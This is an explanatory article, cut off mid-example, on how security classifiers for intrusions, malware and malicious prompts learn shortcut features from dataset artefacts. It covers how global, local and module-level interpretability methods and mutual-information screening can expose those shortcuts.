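# Detecting shortcut features in security classifiers with global interpretability methods

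## What shortcut features are and how security data creates them

A security classifier, or detector, is a program that sorts files, network traffic, source code or text into malicious and benign, or into kinds of attack. Its developers collect examples, label each one with the right answer, such as "malware", and describe each one by a list of features, such as the size of a file, the permissions an app requests, or the number of packets in a connection. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features.

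A learning algorithm can use any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with malice. If most of the attacks in a dataset came from one computer, that computer's address predicts attacks very well in that dataset. A detector that relies on the address will score very well on that data, but not on a network without that computer. A shortcut feature is a feature like this one, which the detector relies on and which predicts the label in the collected data but stops predicting it in use. The pattern that makes a shortcut possible is called an artefact, and it results from how people collected, processed or labelled the examples. An artefact does not harm a detector that does not rely on it, so finding one in a dataset does not settle whether a given detector has a shortcut. Global interpretability methods, which describe how a trained model behaves over a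 whole set of inputs, are one way to find out.

### Why an ordinary test misses them

Developers usually split their collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This reveals whether a detector has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because the random split puts the same artefact into both parts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed. Shape, size or position alone was enough to solve the original test, so the test score could not show which one the network used.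 Only out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a source or setting that differs from the training data, could show this. The paper also describes a real pneumonia detector that identified which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token on the scan, and made reasonable predictions from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

### A formal definition and a worked example

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that carries over to security, although their own subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms. Split the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and write *y* for the label. The split qualifies if

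- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*)
- in use, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*)

The spurious part *s* therefore adds information about the label that the core part lacks in the training data, but it adds none when the model is deployed. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on *s*.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory makes 10,000 records, each covering one minute of traffic from one computer. Half are port scans, in which an attacker tries one network port after another to find an open one, and half are ordinary traffic. The core feature is whether the computer contacted more than 20 ports. The spurious feature is whether the sender was M, the machine from which the laboratory launched nearly all its scans. A detector trained on these records is then used to classify 2,000 records from a new network, where M does not exist.

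| Ports contacted | Sent by M? | Laboratory: attacks | Laboratory: benign | New network: attacks | New network: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | Yes | 4,455 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 20 | No | 45 | 495 | 900 | 100 |
| 20 or fewer | Yes | 495 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 or fewer | No | 5 | 4,455 | 100 | 900 |

In the laboratory, 90% of the records with more than 20 ports are attacks. Of these records, 99.9% of those sent by M are attacks (4,455 of 4,460), compared with 8% of those sent by other machines (45 of 540). In every row the majority label follows the sender, so the most accurate rule on these data is to label a record an attack if M sent it and benign otherwise, regardless of the ports. That rule is right on 9,900 of 10,000 records, or 99%, and would score about the same on a random test split. On the new network it labels everything benign, so it misses all 1,000 attacks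 and scores 50%. A detector that used only the ports would have scored 90% in both places, nine points below the sender rule in the laboratory.

Accuracy alone might not reveal the failure. If only 20 of the 2,000 new records had been attacks, the useless detector would still have been 99% accurate.

Here the wrong rule scores better on the laboratory data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If every scan had contacted more than 20 ports and come from M, and no benign record had done either, the port rule and the sender rule would both score 100%. The sender would add nothing to the ports, so the formal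 condition above would fail, yet training might still return the sender rule. Which rule it returns can depend on the random seed that sets a model's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues found that procedures identical except for the seed produced models with different shortcuts. Both situations matter to an auditor because the detector fails in the same way. Finding no shortcut in one trained model is also only weak evidence that the next model trained on the same data will have none.

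Training often ends on the shortcut even when a sound rule is available, for more than one reason. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points to a preference for simple rules, and to cases where the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. In the invented laboratory, the relevant feature, the ports, is misleading 10% of the time, while the spurious one, the sender, is misleading 1% of the time.

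Researchers use the word "shortcut" for different things. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which studies classifiers of encrypted traffic, uses it for a model's tendency to rely on spurious correlations, while others use it for the feature or the decision rule. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. They describe three complementary approaches, which define it as a feature that fails when the data change, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that an adversary can easily disturb. They observe that in all three, a shortcut is easy to learn and does not solve the underlying task. They also prove that if a fully correct core feature exists and a model still makes some errors, some shortcut feature must exist relative to that model. For a two-class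 problem, however, they count any property with exactly two values as a feature, so the theorem does not guarantee that an auditor could name the shortcut or remove it.

### Where the artefacts come from

Researchers can rarely wait for real attacks, so they stage them from a few machines on a schedule. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the standard example of an intrusion detector that learns a range of network addresses instead of any pattern of attack. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a benchmark in which one machine sent 99.50% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. Each category also had its own recording period, which makes the time of recording as good a predictor as the address.

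Malware researchers face a different problem because malicious and benign samples seldom come from the same place. AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, includes apps from Google Play and several Chinese markets. Arp and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen app has a roughly 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while an app flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. A detector can therefore classify many apps correctly by recognising which market they came from. In an appendix, Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on each of three markets and then on a random mixture. The single-market F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.807 to 0.879, compared with 0.885 for the mixture. They interpreted this as clear sampling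 bias, but the mixture beat Google Play alone by only 0.006, so the inflation in that experiment was small. In *Taking the Red Pill*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn that the strategy used to collect source code may also favour certain software versions, programmers or programming languages, any of which can stand in for the label.

If the malware in a collection is several years older than the benign software, a detector can separate the classes by any trace of a file's age, such as the version of a library it calls. Even when the ages match, a random split lets the detector train on samples newer than some of its test samples, an advantage it won't have in use.

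Packing produces a subtler artefact. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide the contents from scanners, while legitimate companies do it to save space or deter copying. If a researcher builds a dataset from packed malware and the unpacked files of a fresh operating system, packing separates the two classes almost perfectly. A detector trained on this dataset will raise false alarms on packed commercial software and may miss unpacked malware.

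Labels are the last source of shortcuts. Roy and Minu note that earlier audits of corporate network datasets found that the labelling procedures depended on the attacker's address and the recording interval. A detector that receives the address as an input can reproduce the labelling procedure, and its score then measures agreement with that procedure. Malware labels often come from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus engines. When researchers discard files on which few engines agree, to get cleaner labels, they also remove the samples that are hard to detect. A human judgement can also leak into the input. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions.

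### Artefacts, habits and simple signals

A crude predictor can reflect a real correlation rather than an artefact. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations created by the sampling process from those that exist in the world but are irrelevant to the task. Machine M is the first kind, because another team in a different laboratory would not find it. Packing can be both, because if malware authors really do pack their programs more often than other programmers, packing is still informative when the classifier is deployed, and a biased choice of benign files only exaggerates the correlation.

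That makes packing a habit of attackers, which they can change. Under the formal definition, such a habit is not spurious when the detector is deployed but becomes spurious once enough attackers abandon it. An auditor who removes the feature as an artefact loses real detection power, but accepting it without comment leaves the detector open to attackers who are willing to stop packing.

A simple signal can also be legitimate. A flood attack works by sending an enormous volume of traffic, so a detector that relies on volume is detecting the attack itself. An attacker cannot remove that volume without ending the flood. Roy and Minu found that three non-linear models caught more than 99.8% of floods and scans from traffic behaviour alone, without addresses, ports or timestamps.

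When a feature looks suspicious, it helps to ask whether a second team collecting data elsewhere would see the same correlation, and whether an attacker could drop the feature and still carry out the attack. The answers also depend on what the detector is for. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and they advise developers to state the objective in advance. For example, a source address is a poor basis for a general intrusion detector but a good one for a blocklist of known offenders.

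### How common the fault is

In the best-known count, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers, published at four leading security conferences between 2011 and 2020, for ten common faults. They judged spurious correlations to be present in six of the papers (20%). Sampling bias, a frequent cause of such correlations, was at least partly present in 90%. Every paper had at least three faults, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the papers' text.

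Two reviewers rated each paper independently and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.832). They chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the 20% is not a precise estimate for the field. It is more likely too low than too high, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and marked a paper "unclear" on this fault when its authors had not tried to explain the model's decisions.

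*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) similarly reviews 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models in security. Its 31% figure for spurious correlations combines four papers in which the fault was present, one in which it was partly present and 17 in which it was only "likely". There is therefore firm evidence for five papers, about 7%. Two of the 72 papers discussed the problem.

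### Three kinds of explanation

Both reviews were hampered because a model's score does not show what the model relies on. Explanation methods are meant to show this, and they differ in how much of the model they cover.

- A **local explanation** accounts for why a model gave one particular output.
- A **global explanation** accounts for how a model behaves over a whole set of inputs.
- A **module-level explanation** accounts for what one part of a model does, such as a coefficient, a split in a decision tree, a layer or a learned feature.

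SHAP and LIME, two local methods that appear throughout the security literature, produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. SHAP takes the gap between the detector's output for one input and its average output, and divides that gap among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the detector's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For an attack record from the invented laboratory, SHAP in its most common form would assign the whole gap to the sender and nothing to the ports.

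## What local, global and module-level explanations each reveal

In the invented laboratory, a SHAP explanation of a single attack record exposes the shortcut, because the detector classifies every record by its sender. Real detectors rarely apply a shortcut to every input. They may use sound features for most inputs and a shortcut for a few, so what an auditor finds depends on which inputs, or which part of the model, the explanation covers.

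| Scope | Question it answers | Answer in the invented laboratory | Shortcut it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Why did this record get this label? | Machine M sent it | One that decides few records, none of them in the auditor's sample |
| Global | What does the detector rely on across all these records? | The sender, by a wide margin | One that matters only for a small class |
| Module-level | What does this part of the detector do? | This split checks whether M was the sender | One spread over many parts, or sitting in a part nobody examined |

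In a small decision tree, the path one record takes is a local explanation, the whole tree is a global one, and a single split is a module-level one. Larger models need a separate method for each kind of explanation.

### Small samples and large averages

Suppose a shortcut determines 2% of a detector's outputs, and an auditor reads local explanations for 50 randomly chosen records. The probability that none of the 50 involves the shortcut is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The auditor would have to read 149 explanations to bring that below 5%.

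Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that an explanation shows the shortcut whenever the model uses it. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that this may not hold. If only half of the explanations reveal the shortcut in cases where the model uses it, the chance that 50 explanations all miss it rises to 0.99^50, about 61%.

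Averaging attributions over every record avoids dependence on which records are picked, but it can hide a shortcut that affects only a few of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records belong to a rare type of attack, which the detector recognises by a shortcut feature. If that feature has an attribution of 0.60 on each of the 100 records and zero on all others, its average over the whole set is 0.006. A feature that contributes 0.05 to every record has an average about eight times as high. The shortcut could therefore rank near the bottom of several dozen features, even though it would probably rank first if attributions were averaged over the rare type alone.

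Surrogates have the same weakness. One that got all 100 rare records wrong would still match the detector on 99% of the data. Low overall fidelity can also mislead, as Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *AI/ML for Network Security*. Their tool, Trustee, extracts a decision tree from a detector and keeps only the branches that cover the most records. A heavily pruned tree may imitate the detector poorly overall but still contain one branch that covers most of a single class and reveals a shortcut.

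Hinns and Martens tried an approach between local and global explanation on image classifiers. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, added a watermark to varying shares of the zebra training images, and averaged local attributions by named region, such as eyes, mane or watermark. The watermark stood out once 15% of the zebra training images carried it, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. However, they computed these averages on test images in which every zebra had a watermark, and they had told the segmentation tool to look for one. The method detected a shortcut that was rare in training, but the experiment did not test whether it would find an unknown shortcut that was also rare in the audited data.

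Clustering attribution maps avoids averaging them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups many attribution maps so that each distinct decision strategy, even an uncommon one, can form its own cluster.

### Looking at one part of the model

For a module-level explanation, the auditor starts from a component and asks what it responds to, so the explanation does not depend on a sample in quite the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this to classifiers of malicious prompts. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the classifier's internal activity as learned features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. It then compares each feature's coefficient when all the training datasets are used with its coefficient when one is left out. If leaving out a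 dataset makes the coefficient shrink sharply or change sign, the study counts the feature as a dataset shortcut.

Some of these features identify a dataset, for example by responding to the email formatting of the Enron collection. Others are active on malicious and benign prompts from several datasets, and predict the label only because of which datasets the researchers happened to combine. A local explanation that highlighted a few words in one prompt would give little hint of either. However, an auditor cannot tell from a suspicious coefficient how many outputs the feature changes, and has to check the detector's behaviour on actual inputs to find out.

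### A worked example: botnet traffic

*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos et al., 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, includes a tutorial on finding shortcuts in a botnet detector. The tutorial uses data from CTU-13, a public collection of about 66 million network flows, each summarizing one connection. The malicious flows, 2.3% of the total, came from virtual machines infected with real malware.

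The detector is a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It uses 12 features, including the start time, the duration, the ports and the number of bytes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious flows and on benign ones, was 86.4%. A single decision tree with nine nodes reached 83.6%.

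Nadeem and colleagues explained 140 test flows: 50 correctly detected attacks, 50 correctly classified benign flows, 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks. Choosing them by outcome was sensible, since a random 140 from the whole collection would have included only about three malicious flows.

A SHAP summary plot showed that the boosted model relied strongly on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The small tree also separated the classes by start time and source port. Although Nadeem and colleagues label the plot "global", each point in it is the local SHAP value of one feature for one flow. Such a plot therefore has the same sampling problem as other local explanations, and it will not show a shortcut that none of the plotted flows involves. That did not matter much here because the model relied so heavily on start time and source port.

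Both features, the start time and the source port, are artefacts. The start time is a count of seconds since 1970, so a flow recorded next month will have a value that never occurred in training. Nadeem and colleagues took a benign flow that the model classified as malicious with a probability of 65% and moved its start time four weeks earlier. The model then classified it as benign with a probability of 94%. This small intervention test is stronger evidence than the plot, but it covers a single flow and does not show how many other verdicts would flip. Operating systems usually assign the source port arbitrarily, but the virtual machines in CTU-13 used only a small set of port numbers.

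Nadeem and colleagues then retrained both models without the two features.

| Model | Balanced accuracy with both features | Balanced accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 86.4% | 74.4% |
| Decision tree | 83.6% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 50%, so the tree had little predictive ability left. Nadeem and colleagues argue that the lower scores are an improvement, because the two features had made the models look better than they would be in practice. Their criticism of the original scores is fair, but they report no test of the retrained models on data from another source, so we don't know whether retraining would make either model work better on a real network.

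Nadeem and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt. One of the missed attacks used destination port 3389, which belongs to the remote desktop protocol, a common target for attackers. The model treated the port as a sign of benign traffic because most of the hosts that use it in CTU-13 are benign. They attribute this to bias in the dataset. Port 3389 was still the top feature for this flow, according to both SHAP and LIME, in the explanations they computed after removing the start time and source port.

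### When SHAP and LIME disagree

SHAP and LIME did not always agree. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the largest attributions to the connection's state and the number of bytes sent, with start time third and source port fifth. LIME ranked source port first and start time second, and gave the state almost no weight. An auditor who read only the top three features would have seen both shortcuts with LIME but only start time with SHAP.

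Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measure this with a quantity they call feature agreement. For two explanations *A* and *B* and a list length *k*, it is

|top-*k* features of *A* ∩ top-*k* features of *B*| / *k*

For this false alarm, the two top-three lists share only the start time, so the agreement is 1/3. Across all 140 flows, Nadeem and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 25.5% on the top three, so the lists shared a little over two of the three features on average. Two random lists of three drawn from 12 features would share an average of 0.75, so the methods agreed far more than by chance. The measure ignores the order of the features and whether each one counts for or against the label.

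Explanation methods have disagreed more on other detectors. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in a separate survey also short-titled *SoK*, criticise the botnet tutorial for relying on LIME and SHAP, which earlier work had found unreliable. They list the ten features that each of several methods ranked as most relevant in a detector of malicious PDF files. The LIME and SHAP lists had three features in common, but no feature appeared in the top three of both.

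More recently, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared explanations on four intrusion datasets. The average overlap between top-five lists ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, where 1 would mean identical lists. Those averages mix different detectors as well as different explanation methods, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed when applied to the same neural network on one dataset. The correlation between their rankings was −0.137, so they did not agree on even the rough order of the features.

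SHAP and LIME can be expected to disagree somewhat, because SHAP explains an output's distance from the average, while LIME estimates how the output changes near one input. Both query the detector on artificial records, and in network data many of these are impossible, such as a connection that does not use TCP but has TCP flags set. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that LIME gave identical top features on every run in 6 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset. When they changed the sampling and made the artificial records obey protocol rules, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575, so consistency across runs is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

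Practitioners have no settled way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A better way to check a suspected shortcut is to change the feature and watch the output, as Nadeem and colleagues did with the start time.

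### Are local methods suited to finding shortcuts?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and similar methods explain only a subset of individual decisions, and can mislead depending on which subset the auditor picks. They extend the criticism to partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies, and to a related kind of plot, although both are usually classed as global methods. In their view, an auditor needs a faithful description of the whole detector, such as a decision tree extracted from it.

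The best evidence for the other side comes from an earlier study. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six local methods on four neural networks: two detectors of Android malware (Drebin+ and DAMD), one of malicious PDF files (Mimicus+) and one of vulnerable source code (VulDeePecker). They used six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy**: how far the detector's score for its original verdict falls when the features ranked highest are removed.
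- **Sparsity**: whether the explanation singles out a few features rather than marking nearly everything as relevant.
- **Completeness**: whether the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
- **Stability**: whether repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- **Efficiency**: whether explanations arrive quickly enough for an analyst's work.
- **Robustness**: whether an attacker can alter an input so that the explanation no longer reflects the verdict.

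Three of the methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, only query the detector from outside. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed LEMNA specifically for security. They objected that LIME assumes the detector behaves linearly near the input and that features are independent. Neither assumption holds for data such as binary code, where the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. LEMNA instead fits a weighted mixture of several linear models and adds a fused lasso penalty, which pushes adjacent features towards similar weights. Guo and colleagues reported that LEMNA had much higher fidelity than existing methods in tests on a PDF malware classifier and a program that finds where functions begin in binary code.

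The remaining three methods use the network's internal parameters. Gradients measures how fast the output changes with each feature, Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The results below are averaged over the four detectors.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is perfect) | Seconds per explanation |
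|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME when the auditor cannot see inside the model, though none of the six methods they tested was robust to attack. LEMNA was less descriptively accurate than LIME for all four detectors, including the two that read sequences of code, where its treatment of neighbouring features should have helped.

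The completeness results matter most for detecting shortcuts. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA learn from altered copies of an input, and they need some of those copies to change class. Deleting features from a malicious app often makes it look benign, but the reverse seldom happens. For most benign apps in Drebin+, too few copies changed class to give a reliable explanation. In one example, Gradients highlighted a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that these three features together were an artefact that the detector used to recognise benign apps. An auditor using only SHAP would have missed it, because SHAP returned zero for every feature in that app.

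Warnecke and colleagues found other artefacts by collecting explanations and comparing the top features with how often each occurs in either class. In the PDF detector, the strongest signs of malice were counts of JavaScript elements, which appeared in 88% of malicious files and about 6% of benign ones. Attackers do use JavaScript, though they could stop. But the detector also used the number of trailer sections, which were present in 98% of malicious files and 89% of benign ones and have no obvious connection with malice. The vulnerability detector gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equality signs. They state that they found artefacts in all four systems, although for DAMD they describe only code patterns that match what the malware does.

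Jacobs and colleagues are right that a handful of local explanations cannot rule out a shortcut, but their objection only partly applies to the PDF result. That result came from the top features for each class across the entire dataset, which is already a global explanation built from local ones. The step from "relevant" to "artefact" is less well supported. Warnecke and colleagues judged from their knowledge of malware and code that these features had nothing to do with security, and they did not check whether the correlations disappeared in data from another source.

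## Screening the data before explaining the model

An auditor can look for possible shortcuts before examining any detector by measuring how well each field in the data predicts the label on its own. This takes little effort because it needs only the labelled data, and it can be done even before the detector is trained.

### Mutual information and its adjusted form

The usual score is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a field reduces uncertainty about the label. For a field *X* and a label *Y*, it is

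I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

The sum runs over every combination of a field value *x* and a label *y*, and the probabilities are shares of the records. The result, in bits, is zero if the field and the label are independent. It cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(*Y*) = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*), which is 1 bit when half the records are attacks. In the invented laboratory, knowing whether a computer contacted more than 20 ports gives 0.531 bits of information about the label, and knowing whether machine M sent the traffic gives 0.919, so the shortcut ranks first.

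Fields with many values cause trouble. If every one of the 10,000 records has its own record number, the number identifies the record and therefore its label. Its mutual information is a full bit, more than the sender's, although a record number says nothing about the next record. A milder case is a field of 1,000 random codes, each attached to ten records. Some codes will land on seven attacks and three benign records by luck, and mutual information counts such accidents as information. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) gives the approximate size of this inflation as

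(*R* − 1)(*C* − 1) / 2*N*

for *R* field values, *C* labels and *N* records, in units of the natural logarithm. For the random codes that comes to 0.05, or 0.072 bits. A two-valued field that really does predict the label 65% of the time carries only 0.066 bits, so the useless codes would probably outrank it.

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, proposed a correction called adjusted mutual information, or AMI. They give several versions, including

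AMI = (I(*X*; *Y*) − E[I]) / (max{H(*X*), H(*Y*)} − E[I])

Here E[I] is the average mutual information over all shufflings of the labels among the records. A field unrelated to the label scores about zero, and a field that matches the label one-to-one scores 1.

| Field | Distinct values | Mutual information (bits) | Expected by chance (bits) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 ports | 2 | 0.531 | under 0.001 | 0.53 |
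| Sent by M | 2 | 0.919 | under 0.001 | 0.92 |
| Record number | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random code | 1,000 | about 0.076 | 0.076 | about 0 |
| Code that fixes the label | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.09 |

The last row shows a weakness of this version. Suppose the laboratory used 500 of the codes only for attacks and the other 500 only for benign traffic. The code would then predict the label perfectly, but its AMI would be far below the ports' because the denominator includes the field's entropy, which is almost 10 bits. This penalty for high entropy shrinks when there are many labels, since H(*Y*) is then larger. For a two-class detector, an auditor can avoid it by ranking fields on the numerator alone, which is 0.92 bits for both the sender and the code.

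Missing values can also distort a ranking. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) found in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* that subtracting the average score expected by chance did not make rankings fair. In their tests with squared correlation, relationships measured on fewer data points still ranked first too often. Many network fields appear in only some packets, so this bias could affect a traffic audit.

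### How BiasSeeker screens network traffic

*Bias in the Shadows* presents BiasSeeker, a semi-automated tool that applies AMI to encrypted traffic. The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract every available field from each packet with tshark, a tool built on the packet analyser Wireshark.
2. Convert the fields to numbers. An IP address becomes a 32-bit integer, for example, and each domain name gets an index.
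3. Remove constant fields, nearly constant fields and trivial ones such as the frame number, then compute the AMI between each remaining field and the label.
4. Rank the fields and keep the top few as suspects.
5. Sort the suspects into three categories, using knowledge of network protocols.
6. Apply the check that fits each category.

| Category | Examples | Why it is suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
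| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, the server name sent when an encrypted connection opens | They may reveal how the researchers collected or labelled the data | Expert judgement, usually followed by removal |
| Relative artefacts | TCP sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps | Their absolute values identify a session or a host | Replace each value with a difference and see how far the AMI falls |
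| Task-agnostic fields | TCP window size, checksums, time to live | They reflect network conditions or packet handling | Compare the field's distribution for the same class in two datasets |

The third check uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(*v*) log [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)], where P and Q are the shares of packets with value *v* in the two datasets. It is zero when the distributions are identical. BiasSeeker computes it for each class and averages the results.

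Two of the design choices carry risks. Removing nearly constant fields can discard a shortcut for a rare attack, since a marker present on 1% of records has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Scoring packets individually makes the chance correction too weak, because packets from one connection share a label and often a port. If each connection gets a random source port, the port will appear informative even though it doesn't help predict the label of a new connection. Shuffling the labels of whole connections would correct for this.

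The study applied the screen to 19 public datasets covering VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted mobile and web applications. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks, but the other strong candidates for shortcuts varied by task. Hardware addresses and window size were prominent for malware, and server names, sequence numbers and timestamps were prominent for applications. Replacing absolute timestamps with relative ones reduced the AMI most for malware and least for VPN traffic. Relative and absolute sequence numbers scored about the same for VPN traffic.

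For the third category, the study compared the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and on a 10 Mbps network with long delays and lost packets. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size, compared with 0.53 for TCP flags, 0.06 for TCP length and 0.05 for IP length. Window size clearly depends on the network. Checksums varied less between the two networks, but the study kept them on its list of suspects based on expert judgement, because they have no meaningful connection with the type of traffic.

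### One-feature rules and other minimal models

Another quick check is to train a one-rule detector, which compares one feature with one threshold, such as "malicious if the computer contacted more than 20 ports". If the one-rule detector scores nearly as well as a complex one, the complex detector's score is not evidence that it has learned anything subtle.

In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained small random forests on ten intrusion datasets with the destination port as the only input. Random forests combine the votes of several decision trees. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 100% on test sets with equal numbers of attacks and benign records. Attacks such as port scans spread across many ports, while the staged benign traffic used only a few services. Accuracy was lower where the attacks flooded ordinary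 web ports, reaching at most 66% on two such subsets.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of test set. On NSL-KDD, which records the service instead of the port, accuracy was 90% with a random split but 75% on the official test set, which contains attacks absent from the training data.

In a second study, *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) examined 17 traffic datasets. They removed known shortcuts such as addresses and ports from most of the datasets, then trained a one-rule model for each remaining feature. They also averaged the outputs of all the rules that beat guessing. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random malicious record a higher score than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

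| Dataset | What it contains | AUROC of the averaged rules |
|---|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1 | Denial-of-service attacks | 0.997 |
| CIC-MalMem2022 | Malware in computer memory | 0.996 |
| CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 | Malicious PDF files | 0.986 |
| CCCS-CIC-AndMal2020 | Android malware | 0.953 |
| NSL-KDD | Several kinds of intrusion | 0.929 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Several kinds of intrusion | 0.776 |
| CTU-13 | Botnet traffic | 0.5 |

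On USB-IDS-1, a single threshold on the initial TCP window size scored 0.999. D'hooge and colleagues argue that such scores are often close to those of recently proposed detectors, and that the datasets are too uniform to justify complex models. However, they do not print the complex models' scores alongside their own.

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) compared LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, with a random forest trained on just three features of the same traffic (total TCP size, total packet size and duration). LUCID uses ten features from each of the first several packets in a connection, which gave 100 inputs in their test. Both models had an accuracy of 0.997. The dataset's creators had aimed every denial-of-service attack at the same default web page, so in 97% of the attack connections the reply totalled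 about 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in benign traffic. This size is an artefact, because a different target page would have produced a different one.

A minimal model can score well using either a legitimate signal, such as a flood's volume, or an artefact. Adding data from other collections can help separate the two cases. For distributed denial-of-service attacks, the averaged rules scored 0.999 on a corrected version of one 2017 dataset but 0.842 on a collection that merged the same type of attack from three datasets. D'hooge and colleagues attribute the drop to the merged collection's greater variety, but they had also removed more suspect features from it, so variety may not explain the whole drop.

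### Shortcuts that no single field reveals

*Bias in the Shadows* argues for examining only the top of the list, but neither step of its argument holds in general. The first step is that if a model exploits a field as a shortcut, the field's mutual information with the label must be greater than zero. The second is that the field should therefore appear among the top-ranked ones.

The second step fails because mutual information can be above zero and still be tiny. Suppose half of 10,000 records are attacks, and a marker appears on 100 of those attacks and on no other records. A detector could classify those 100 perfectly by the marker, but the marker's mutual information with the label is only 0.010 bits.

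The first step fails for combinations of fields. Imagine a laboratory that tries to prevent a shortcut by swapping the roles of its two machines halfway through the recording, with 2,500 records in each cell:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Attack | Benign |
| Tuesday | Benign | Attack |

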